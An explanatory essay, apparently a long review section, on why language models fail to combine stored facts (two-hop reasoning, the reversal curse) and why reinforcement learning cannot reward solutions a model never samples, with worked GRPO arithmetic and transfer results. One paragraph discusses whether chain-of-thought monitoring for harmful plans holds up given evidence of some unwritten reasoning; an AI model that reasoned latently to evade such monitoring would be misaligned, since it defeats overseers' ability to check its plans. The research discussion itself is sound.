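Results from worlds of 40,000 facts may not apply to models trained on much of the internet. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. Each of 693 sets of facts gave a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 sets, they also trained the models to answer the two-step question of where the person's spouse was born, both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the single facts, in 30 wordings.

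The models recalled the individual facts in these 243 sets but did no better than chance when they had to name the city immediately. They usually got the city right if they could write the spouse's name first.

The missing second copy can explain only part of this. If a large model stored facts at random depths, the first fact would be below the second about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues then trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy remained at chance. They suggest that training shapes the bridge's two roles separately. The first fact trains the model to produce the spouse's name as an answer, and the second trains it to respond to that name in a question. The internal state that produces the name may be useless for looking up a fact about the person.

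Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found more direct evidence for this in a small model. In the earlier example, this would mean taking the model's internal state after "Ilse, husband" and inserting it in place of "Tomas" in the question about his birthplace. When they did this for combinations outside the training data, the model completely failed to find the answer. They then added training examples that only map each bridge to itself, such as "Tomas" to "Tomas". These examples contain no information about anybody, yet in the simplest setting they raised accuracy on two-step questions to nearly 100%, even though training included no two-step questions. When only some of the bridges had such examples, accuracy roughly matched the share of bridges covered.

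*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model. When training includes these examples, the model's internal representations of the bridge in its two roles align, and the model can answer two-step questions. Without them, the representations stay almost at right angles, so what the model learns about the bridge in one role barely affects the other.

However, it's doubtful that the models of Lin and colleagues work through two steps. A network with a single layer, which can't do one lookup after another, learned the task in much the same way. It formed a direct association between Ilse and Turin because that was the simplest set of weights that fit all the examples. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine, in both the one-layer network and full transformers.

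### When language models do combine facts

Balesni and colleagues found three conditions under which language models could answer two-step questions without written reasoning. Two of these were having both facts in the prompt and having both in the same training document. When both facts are in one document, the model may not need to combine them, because it can learn to associate the person directly with the city.

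In the third and most informative condition, they taught Llama facts about invented people, such as a person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language, which the model could know only from pre-training. Llama answered about 20% of these two-step questions correctly, averaged over 17 such sets of facts. It answered only about 65% of the direct questions about the second fact correctly, so it got roughly a third of the two-step questions that its knowledge allowed. Memorised answers don't explain the result, because the invented people could not have appeared in pre-training.

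Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. The order of the facts may be part of the explanation. In all 17 sets the new fact came first and the old one second, the order that worked for He and colleagues. Pre-training text mentions the creator of a well-known language in many settings, and some of them probably require the model to identify the language from context before using the fact. An invented fact learned in a few days of fine-tuning has not appeared in such a range of settings.

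Balesni and colleagues asked this because, if models can only do complicated reasoning by writing it down, people can monitor that writing for signs of harmful plans. The complete failures on invented facts seem to support this hope, but the 20% result shows there is no general barrier to reasoning without writing it down. The gap between answers with and without written reasoning may also be shrinking in larger models, though it is hard to rule out memorised answers on real-world questions.

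### Why writing the intermediate answer helps

When a model writes "Tomas", the name becomes part of its input for the next token. The name enters at the bottom of the network, as it did when the model learned where Tomas was born, so the lower layers can look up his birthplace as usual. The model doesn't need a second copy of the fact. It also doesn't need to turn an internal state for an answer into one for a question, because writing and rereading the name does that. The model can therefore handle a new question by answering two questions it practiced in training.

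This works only if the model breaks the question down correctly and can answer each part in the direction the question requires. Developers therefore train models to write useful steps, either from examples or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can reward only combinations the model tries.

### The reversal curse

The parts of a single fact also have roles, one as the question and the other as the answer. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts trained with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

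For the facts with the name first, Berglund and colleagues found that the model assigned the right name no higher probability after the description than a random name. The reversed fact was therefore not just too weak to show up in the model's answers. Using larger models, rewording each fact 30 times, and including other facts in both orders didn't help.

They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a parent of 79% of them, but given those parents' names, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. It identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names occurred in the training text.

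### The gradient in one direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the failure with a very simple language model. In its simplest form, the model is a table with one row for each possible current token and one column for each possible next token. The entry s(A, B) is the score of B as the next token after A. The model converts the scores in row A into probabilities, and a training step on "A, then B" changes that row as follows:

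s(A, B) ← s(A, B) + η(1 − p(B))

s(A, C) ← s(A, C) − ηp(C)

The second line applies to every token C other than B. Row B has no effect on the prediction, so its gradient is exactly zero.

With four tokens and all scores at 0, each token starts with a probability of 25%. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises s(A, B) to 0.75 and lowers the other scores in row A to −0.25. The probability of B after A rises to 48%. The probability of A after B is still 25%, because the step didn't change row B.

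The same table shows why the model fails at two-step questions when it answers directly. Training on "A, then B" and "B, then C" raises s(A, B) and s(B, C). The direct answer depends on s(A, C), which training on "A, then B" *lowers* because C is a wrong answer in that example. Here, the probability of C after A falls from 25% to 17%. If the model writes B first, it uses only the two entries that training raised.

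Real models don't have a separate weight for each pair of tokens, so training on a fact in one direction could in principle affect the reverse. Zhu and colleagues also analysed a model whose tokens have random embeddings and share one set of weights. They proved that with large enough embeddings, the loss on a reversed fact stays high while the training loss falls arbitrarily low. This holds even when the model trains on all the other facts in both directions. The proofs cover only this model and a simplified one-layer transformer, but their experiments with multi-layer transformers gave similar results.

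### Facts in the prompt

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt. Both names are in the input, so the model can connect them through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. This requires only the general skill of finding and relating things in a text, which pre-training has trained on an enormous number of different facts. By contrast, the model can retrieve a fact stored in its weights only through the particular associations that training built.

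Models can also fail to combine facts that are given in the prompt. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that language models tend to guess at random when a prompt mixes the two relevant statements with distracting ones. They trained a three-layer transformer on such prompts, and it also guessed for a long time during training before suddenly reaching 100% accuracy, so relating facts in a prompt is itself a skill that may need training.

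Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro the harder comparison task with thousands of facts in the prompt. The best result was 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and written reasoning did not help. The small transformer that scored 99.3% had stored the same kind of facts in its weights after very long training. Prompts work best when the relevant facts are few and easy to find.

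### Repairs for the reversal curse

The most direct fix is to train the model in the missing direction too. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on each text both forwards and backwards, with chosen pieces such as names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. The researchers point out that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text don't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

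Another approach changes the training task so that the model has to predict both ends of a fact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks within a text, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method that reduces Llama's dependence on left-to-right order improved its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore missing words from the text on both sides, also avoid the curse, according to a 2025 study cited in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

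Ma and colleagues adapted the idea of mapping a name to itself to help models recall facts in reverse, without using reversed facts or a new training method. They proved that this is enough for a one-layer transformer to do so under certain assumptions. In a pre-trained model with a billion parameters, it raised accuracy on reversed facts about married couples from near zero to about 50%.

The wording of the added examples mattered a great deal. Plain ones such as "The name of Ilse is Ilse" had no effect on reversal. The version that worked was closer to "The wife of Ilse's husband is Ilse". This trains the model to produce "Ilse" in answer to a question about a wife, although it does not state that Tomas's wife is Ilse. The training data therefore contains more of the reverse direction than the description suggests. The model also learned a shortcut, and sometimes named Tomas as his own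 wife. Accuracy was almost 100% when each name was a one-token number but only 10% for names of three tokens, so this may not be a practical remedy for some time.

### A test for combined knowledge

One way to predict whether a model can use a piece of knowledge to answer a new question is to ask whether training used that knowledge in the role the question requires, and at the same point in the computation. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on many wordings of "The head of Project Heron is Ana Ruiz". From earlier training, the model knows that Project Heron replaced Project Egret and where Ruiz, a public figure, went to university. It must answer each question immediately.

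| Question | Role of the new fact | Used in this role in training? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the head of Project Heron? | The only step | Yes | Right |
| Where did the head of Project Heron study? | First of two steps | Yes, since the lookup is the same | Sometimes right |
| Who is the head of the project that replaced Egret? | Second of two steps | No | Usually wrong |
| Which project does Ana Ruiz head? | Reversed | No | Usually wrong |

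The test gives only a rough forecast. A model can still fail the second question, because success also depends on whether earlier training used the fact about Ruiz's university as a second step. A model that runs the same layers repeatedly may answer the third correctly after much more training.

Adding the sentence about Ruiz to the prompt should make all four questions easy. Letting the model write out its steps should let it answer the third, because once it has written "Project Heron", the remaining question is one from its training. The fourth has no such intermediate step, but a model could answer it by listing the company's projects and recalling the head of each until it reaches Ruiz.

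## Why reinforcement learning cannot reward what a model never tries

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems in steps, because it requires only a program that checks final answers, not worked solutions. The model trains on its own attempts, so a solution it never produces can't earn a reward.

### The policy gradient

Take one prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the model gives the response y. The reward r(y) is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training tries to raise the average reward J, which is the sum of π(y)r(y) over every possible response. Because ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y) ÷ π(y), the gradient is

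∇J = Σ r(y)∇π(y) = Σ π(y)r(y)∇log π(y)

Weighting each term by π(y) turns the sum into an average over the responses that the model itself generates. Nobody can add up every possible response, so developers sample G attempts and average over those:

∇J ≈ (1/G)[r(y₁)∇log π(y₁) + … + r(y_G)∇log π(y_G)]

The policy gradient has one term for each attempt the model samples. That term raises the attempt's probability in proportion to its reward, so a response the model never sampled has no term.

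### Groups that produce no update

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version of this method, treats the attempts at one prompt as a group and replaces each reward rᵢ with the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has one of −0.38. The update makes the successful attempt more probable and the failures less probable. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is 0 and the group changes nothing. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation so that they never divide zero by zero.)

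Some developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. That penalty can have a gradient even when every attempt fails, but it only pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For groups of 16, this is almost 100% when p is 50%. It falls to 15% when p is 1% or 99%, and to 0.16% when p is 0.01%.

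Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5 times in 100,000 attempts, and developers give it 64 attempts at each of 2,000 prompts. The chance of at least one success on a given prompt is 1 − 0.99995⁶⁴, or 0.32%, so the model would succeed at least once on about 6 prompts. The rest would produce no update. A separate test of 150 problems, with 64 attempts at each, would have a 62% chance of showing no successes, even though training would have a few to reward.

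Progress from such a low starting point is slow. In a model with a single adjustable score for the correct solution, a step of supervised training on that solution raises the score by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the model produces the solution. A policy-gradient step raises it by ηp(1 − p) on average, because the model produces the solution only a fraction p of the time. With a learning rate of 1 and p starting at 5 in 100,000, supervised training raises p above one half in 11 steps, while the policy gradient takes about 20,000. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the update from a single success in a group of 64 about eight times larger, but it can't help a group with no successes.

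### Penalties and the answers the model did not sample

A method that gives every wrong answer a fixed penalty changes the model even when all its attempts fail. Penalising one answer shifts probability to the others, including answers the model has never tried, but very little goes to answers the model rarely gives.

Suppose a model has three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and only C is correct. The model samples a wrong answer and gets a reward of −1. A policy-gradient step lowers the score of the sampled answer by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and raises the score of each other answer by η times that answer's probability. The table shows one step with η = 1.

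| Answer | Before | After a penalty on A | After a penalty on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| B | 9.9% | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| C (correct) | 0.1% | 0.108% | 0.044% |

Penalizing A lowers its probability by 1.93 percentage points, of which B gains 1.92 and C gains 0.008. Penalizing B instead cuts C's probability by more than half, because of the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described.

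GRPO doesn't produce even this small gain for C. If a group contains only A and B, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0. The model has to sample C before training penalises A and B.

Reinforcement learning can still improve a model's performance on problems it never attempted in training, because the same weights produce all of its responses. Researchers disagree about how large this improvement is.

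### The case that training only makes existing solutions more frequent

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on maths, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it solves the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

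With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the original models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then solved more. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, training raised the average score from a single attempt at the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

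Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves within many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. It averages 16% on a single attempt and almost always solves both problems within 256. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but the model now solves only one of the problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Training increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved.

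They concluded that the training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, and that the original model limits what the trained one can solve. On a hard maths test, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that comparison covered only two problems.

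Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, since a model given hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the successful attempts at 25 school maths problems that the original model rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

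Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did raise pass@k well above the original model's at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The results differ because the policy gradient is computed only from solutions the model samples itself, whereas distillation trains the student on the teacher's solutions, however unlikely the student was to write them.

### The case that training can teach new combinations

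Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that such tests are unlikely to reveal a new skill. If a model can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, reinforcement learning gives it little incentive to learn anything else. They also argue that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide gains on the hard ones, an effect they call the "reranking illusion".

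Yuan and colleagues built a task that could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. It uses 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does on its own. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in turn, rewarding only the final answer. The test problems combined functions that the model had never had to combine during reinforcement learning.

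Although training had used problems with no more than two functions, accuracy rose from 5% to around 30% on problems with three and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions gave almost no improvement on problems with three or more. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues' account predicts that the lead should shrink as the number of attempts increases.

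Training also changed the type of mistake the model made. On problems with three functions, more than half of the original model's failures came from ignoring the combination, for instance by applying one function and stopping. After training, these failures disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were errors in carrying out a single function. The improvement carried over to an arithmetic puzzle whose basic skills the model had learned separately.

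The original model already had a high pass@k on problems with two functions, so the training problems gave it plenty of successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues also kept only the groups of 16 attempts that included both successes and failures. The new ability appeared on longer problems, where shared weights carried over what the model had learned on shorter ones. These results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning can reward a combination the model never produces.

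The successes alone don't account for the whole gain, however. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model repeatedly on its own correct attempts at the same two-function problems, a method called rejection fine-tuning. That model scored only 15% on new two-function problems and never more than 2.6% on three-function problems, compared with 64% and 27% with reinforcement learning.

A possible reason is that reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a similar gap in a small model that simplifies strings of symbols. Rejection fine-tuning led the model to write many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid, reusable ones. The model first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several into one. The merged steps let it solve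 problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given far more attempts.

Other experiments show how much the training problems matter. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills. The models usually scored above 69% on each skill but failed on problems that required two skills together, which fits Yuan and colleagues' result for training on single functions. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they passed 60% to 70% of tests that combined features in new ways, up from nearly zero. They still scored close to zero when a test required a different kind of solution, such as finding a perfectly periodic path.

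### The edge of competence

Neither side of the dispute knew exactly what its models had learned in pre-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it requires and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

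In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model could solve nearly all of these, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then applied reinforcement learning to copies of this model, each on a different range of difficulty.

Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems from the pre-training range, whichever range of problems it trained on, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on the harder problems, by up to 42 percentage points in the best conditions. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little because the model almost never earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence", where groups of attempts are likely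 to contain both successes and failures.

The edge of the model's competence can move during training. As the model gets better at problems with 12 operations, it may start to solve a few with 15, and reinforcement learning can then reward those solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest regularly checking which problems the model fails in a single attempt but solves at least once in many, and training on those.

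A second experiment varied how much of the model's pre-training text used a particular setting. Most of the problems were about animals in zoos and had 2 to 20 operations. The rest, 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text, were about teachers and schools and had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations.

Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, but at 1% it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations. Consistent with this, rewards did not rise during training when the model had seen too few school problems beforehand. The arithmetic was the same in both settings, but the model also had to handle new names and relationships that the text leaves unstated, such as which kinds of school make up a city's total.

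The 1% threshold is specific to this experiment, where 1% of pre-training is about 100 million tokens and 0.1% is still about 10 million. The content of those tokens also matters. When the 0.1% included school problems with 2 to 20 operations instead of only two, the skill carried over strongly, even when reinforcement learning used no school problems.

The choice of problems used in reinforcement learning can matter as well. When pre-training contained 1% two-operation school problems, reinforcement learning with 0% or 1% school problems improved performance on them only slightly. Raising the share to about 10% raised pass@128 on them by more than 76 points. So a little pre-training on a skill can be enough for reinforcement learning to improve it, but the model may still need to practice that skill during reinforcement learning.

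### Models that know both steps but never combine them

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) separates two conditions that people in this dispute tend to mix up. The first is whether a model can carry out each primitive when asked for it directly. The second is support, the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. A model can carry out every primitive and still have too little support to be useful.

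The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying F and then G to 72915 gives 29157 and then 59157. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and the model gets a reward only if every step is right.

Qu prepared six versions of each of three small language models. Some learned only F and others learned both F and G, and some then trained on 100 or 300 worked compositions. For the versions that started with only F, these compositions were the only examples of G. Qu then trained every version with the same GRPO reinforcement learning. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

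| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 compositions | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 compositions | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 compositions | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 compositions | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

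In the fourth row, all three models could carry out F and G separately with almost perfect accuracy, but none solved any of the test problems in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not help the two Qwen models. Their training on single operations may have taught them to perform one operation and stop, as Yuan and colleagues' model often did before reinforcement learning.

Gemma improved because it had more support than the test showed. Before reinforcement learning began, it solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If all the prompts are equally hard, that is about 5 successes in 100,000 attempts, the same rate as in the earlier example. Qu looked for this explanation only after seeing Gemma's result, and reports this count only for Gemma. The comparison with the Qwen models would be stronger if it included their counts.

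A hundred worked compositions were enough to change the outcome for both Qwen models, provided they already knew F and G. After those examples, Qwen3-1.7B could solve 18.0% of the test problems within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 48.2%. So reinforcement learning did more than improve the model's success rate on problems it could already solve within 64 attempts. But Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts in some tests, and Qu's results don't rule out that the starting model would catch up if given many more attempts.

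With 300 compositions, Qwen3-1.7B could already solve 89.3% of the problems within 64 attempts (its pass@64). Reinforcement learning then improved its single-attempt accuracy more than its pass@64, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

Qu's results also limit what Yuan and colleagues' findings imply. For two of the three models, it was not enough to know the primitives and train on problems that require combining them, because the training also needed some complete successes. The primitives still made a large difference, as Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.1% after 300 compositions if it had first learned both operations, compared with 0.3% if it had learned only F.

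### A skill that worked only inside a composition

In isolated tests before reinforcement learning, the models that had learned F alone and then seen 300 compositions carried out G correctly at most 1% of the time. Yet they could solve some complete problems, all of which required G.

A test of primitives would therefore have classified G as missing. According to Qu, isolated tests may not reveal skills that a model can use in context. Training had used G only as one step among several, so a prompt for G alone was a new kind of input. Models failed in a similar way on two-step questions that used a fact in a role it had not had in training.

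*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports better transfer in this direction. Training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably help with combined tasks. The two results are compatible because Qu tested G alone before reinforcement learning. Still, Qu's models show that the transfer isn't automatic. For this reason, Qu doesn't claim that testing primitives improves predictions beyond those based on support alone.

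### Making the first successes possible

Developers can get a model to try correct solutions by training it on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this on problems that chain four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. When supervised training on compositions came first, it brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. The two stages together had half the training-token budget of the direct method.

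*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar result with chains of algebra problems. When supervised training included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it gave no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. Differences in support could explain the disagreement, since Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts.

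Even when a model sometimes produces the right behavior, reinforcement learning may not improve it further. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* found that supervised training established the ability to combine skills, and that reinforcement learning maintained the ability without extending it. When a simpler procedure could solve all the supervised examples, the models failed every test problem, even with 64 attempts.

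Partial credit can also produce an update when every attempt ends in the wrong answer. If a checker scores each step, a response with eight correct steps gets a higher reward than one with three, so the rewards in the group are no longer identical. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for correct steps to discourage right answers reached by bad reasoning. This raised single-attempt accuracy by 4% to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. But partial credit can reward only the steps that the model takes.

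### Larger models and less artificial problems

The two controlled studies used very small models and tasks with known steps and answers that a program could check. Zhang and colleagues' model had 100 million parameters, and Qu's models had between one and two billion. In ordinary maths or programming, a problem may have many valid solutions with different steps, so it's harder to tell which primitives a model needs or whether a failed test shows that one is missing.

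A larger model may sometimes solve a task that these small ones never solve, either because its pre-training included similar solutions or because it makes fewer mistakes in a long chain of steps. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, but did not control their pre-training. The exact thresholds in the small experiments, such as 1% exposure or 300 compositions, therefore can't be used to predict what a leading model will learn.

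If a model fails at every attempt in a group, and the reward is only right or wrong, the rewards are identical and GRPO gets no information from that group about how to solve the problem. This is true for models of any size, though size affects how often a whole group fails.

Some evidence comes from a task between these extremes, in which Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could find valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 before. Those rare early successes matter because training needs only a few to begin. The merged steps the model learned also worked on one circuit pattern that training had never required.

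## How far current models carry trained skills into new tasks

The new circuit pattern in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment was still a logic circuit. Developers want wider transfer, so that training on maths and programming problems also improves a model's work on contracts, medical questions and office software. The most direct way to measure this is to train a model on one kind of task and test it on others.

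### From maths and code to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in maths, programming and subjects such as law, finance and medicine. All the models had developers who disclosed which problems they used for training. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

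Those averages depend on a few models. Three of the 18 lost more than 20 points each outside the domains they had practised. Without those three, the average gain is 1.2 points in practised domains and 1.3 points elsewhere. This doesn't show that skills transfer well, because removing the worst results raises the average. One training method produced both extremes. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 30 points in programming, the domain it had practised, but lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model gained 25 points in programming and 24 elsewhere.

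Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a much larger model's solutions. They trained three copies with the same settings on 40,000 problems each: one on maths, one on programming and one on other subjects. The maths copy improved at maths and programming, but both it and the programming copy got worse at the other subjects. The third copy improved at maths but got worse at the subjects it was trained on.

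Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over when two domains share a pattern of reasoning. Maths and programming both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may require judgement about a long and ambiguous document. This explanation fits the results for the first two copies. To explain the third, they suggest that looser reasoning already includes the skills of exact reasoning. If so, it is odd that the training did not improve looser reasoning itself.

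Maths training can lower or raise a model's accuracy in other domains. It raised the DeepSeek model's maths accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered its average accuracy in the other domains by 1.8. The same training raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's maths accuracy by 6.5 points and its average in the other domains by 1.4. In both models, the change in maths accuracy was about 5 points higher than the average change in the other domains.

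### From one environment to another

Transfer is harder for agents, which are language models that act over many turns, choosing an action and then reading the result. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in five text environments. Agents shop online in WebShop, answer questions with a search engine in SearchQA, make Minecraft items in TextCraft, do household chores in ALFWorld and move around a grid in BabyAI.

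Skills carried over well within an environment. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The table shows how many percentage points the same model's score changed in each of the five environments after training in one of them.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
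| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere, about 8% as much. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 50.7 points in the training environment and 3.3 points elsewhere.

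Transfer was largest from SearchQA to WebShop because both environments require searching. The original model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

Training in a second environment usually worked much better than relying on transfer. When Xi and colleagues trained the WebShop agent further on TextCraft, it reached 82.5% there, slightly more than an agent trained on TextCraft alone. Its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. The model could therefore learn both skills, but training on WebShop hadn't taught it the skill it needed for TextCraft.

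### Which environments transfer best

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well an agent does in other environments. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated laboratory, SciWorld. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, even after reinforcement learning, so before the main experiment they fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld.

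After that preparation, reinforcement learning in any one environment lowered the score of Liu and colleagues' model in all three others. Xi and colleagues more often found small gains. The difference may be because Liu and colleagues' model had already trained in three of the four environments, so its scores had further to fall.

Some training environments did less damage than others. For each test environment, Liu and colleagues ranked the agents trained in other environments. They then added up each agent's three ranks, so the best possible total was 3. They compared these totals with the average length of the text describing each situation and the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps.

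| Training environment | Characters per description | Steps per attempt | Total of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Training transferred best to new tasks from the two environments that combined long descriptions with long or difficult plans. Similarity of subject mattered less. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but an agent trained on ALFWorld scored 10.0% in SciWorld, while one trained on the abstract Sokoban puzzle scored 13.0% there.

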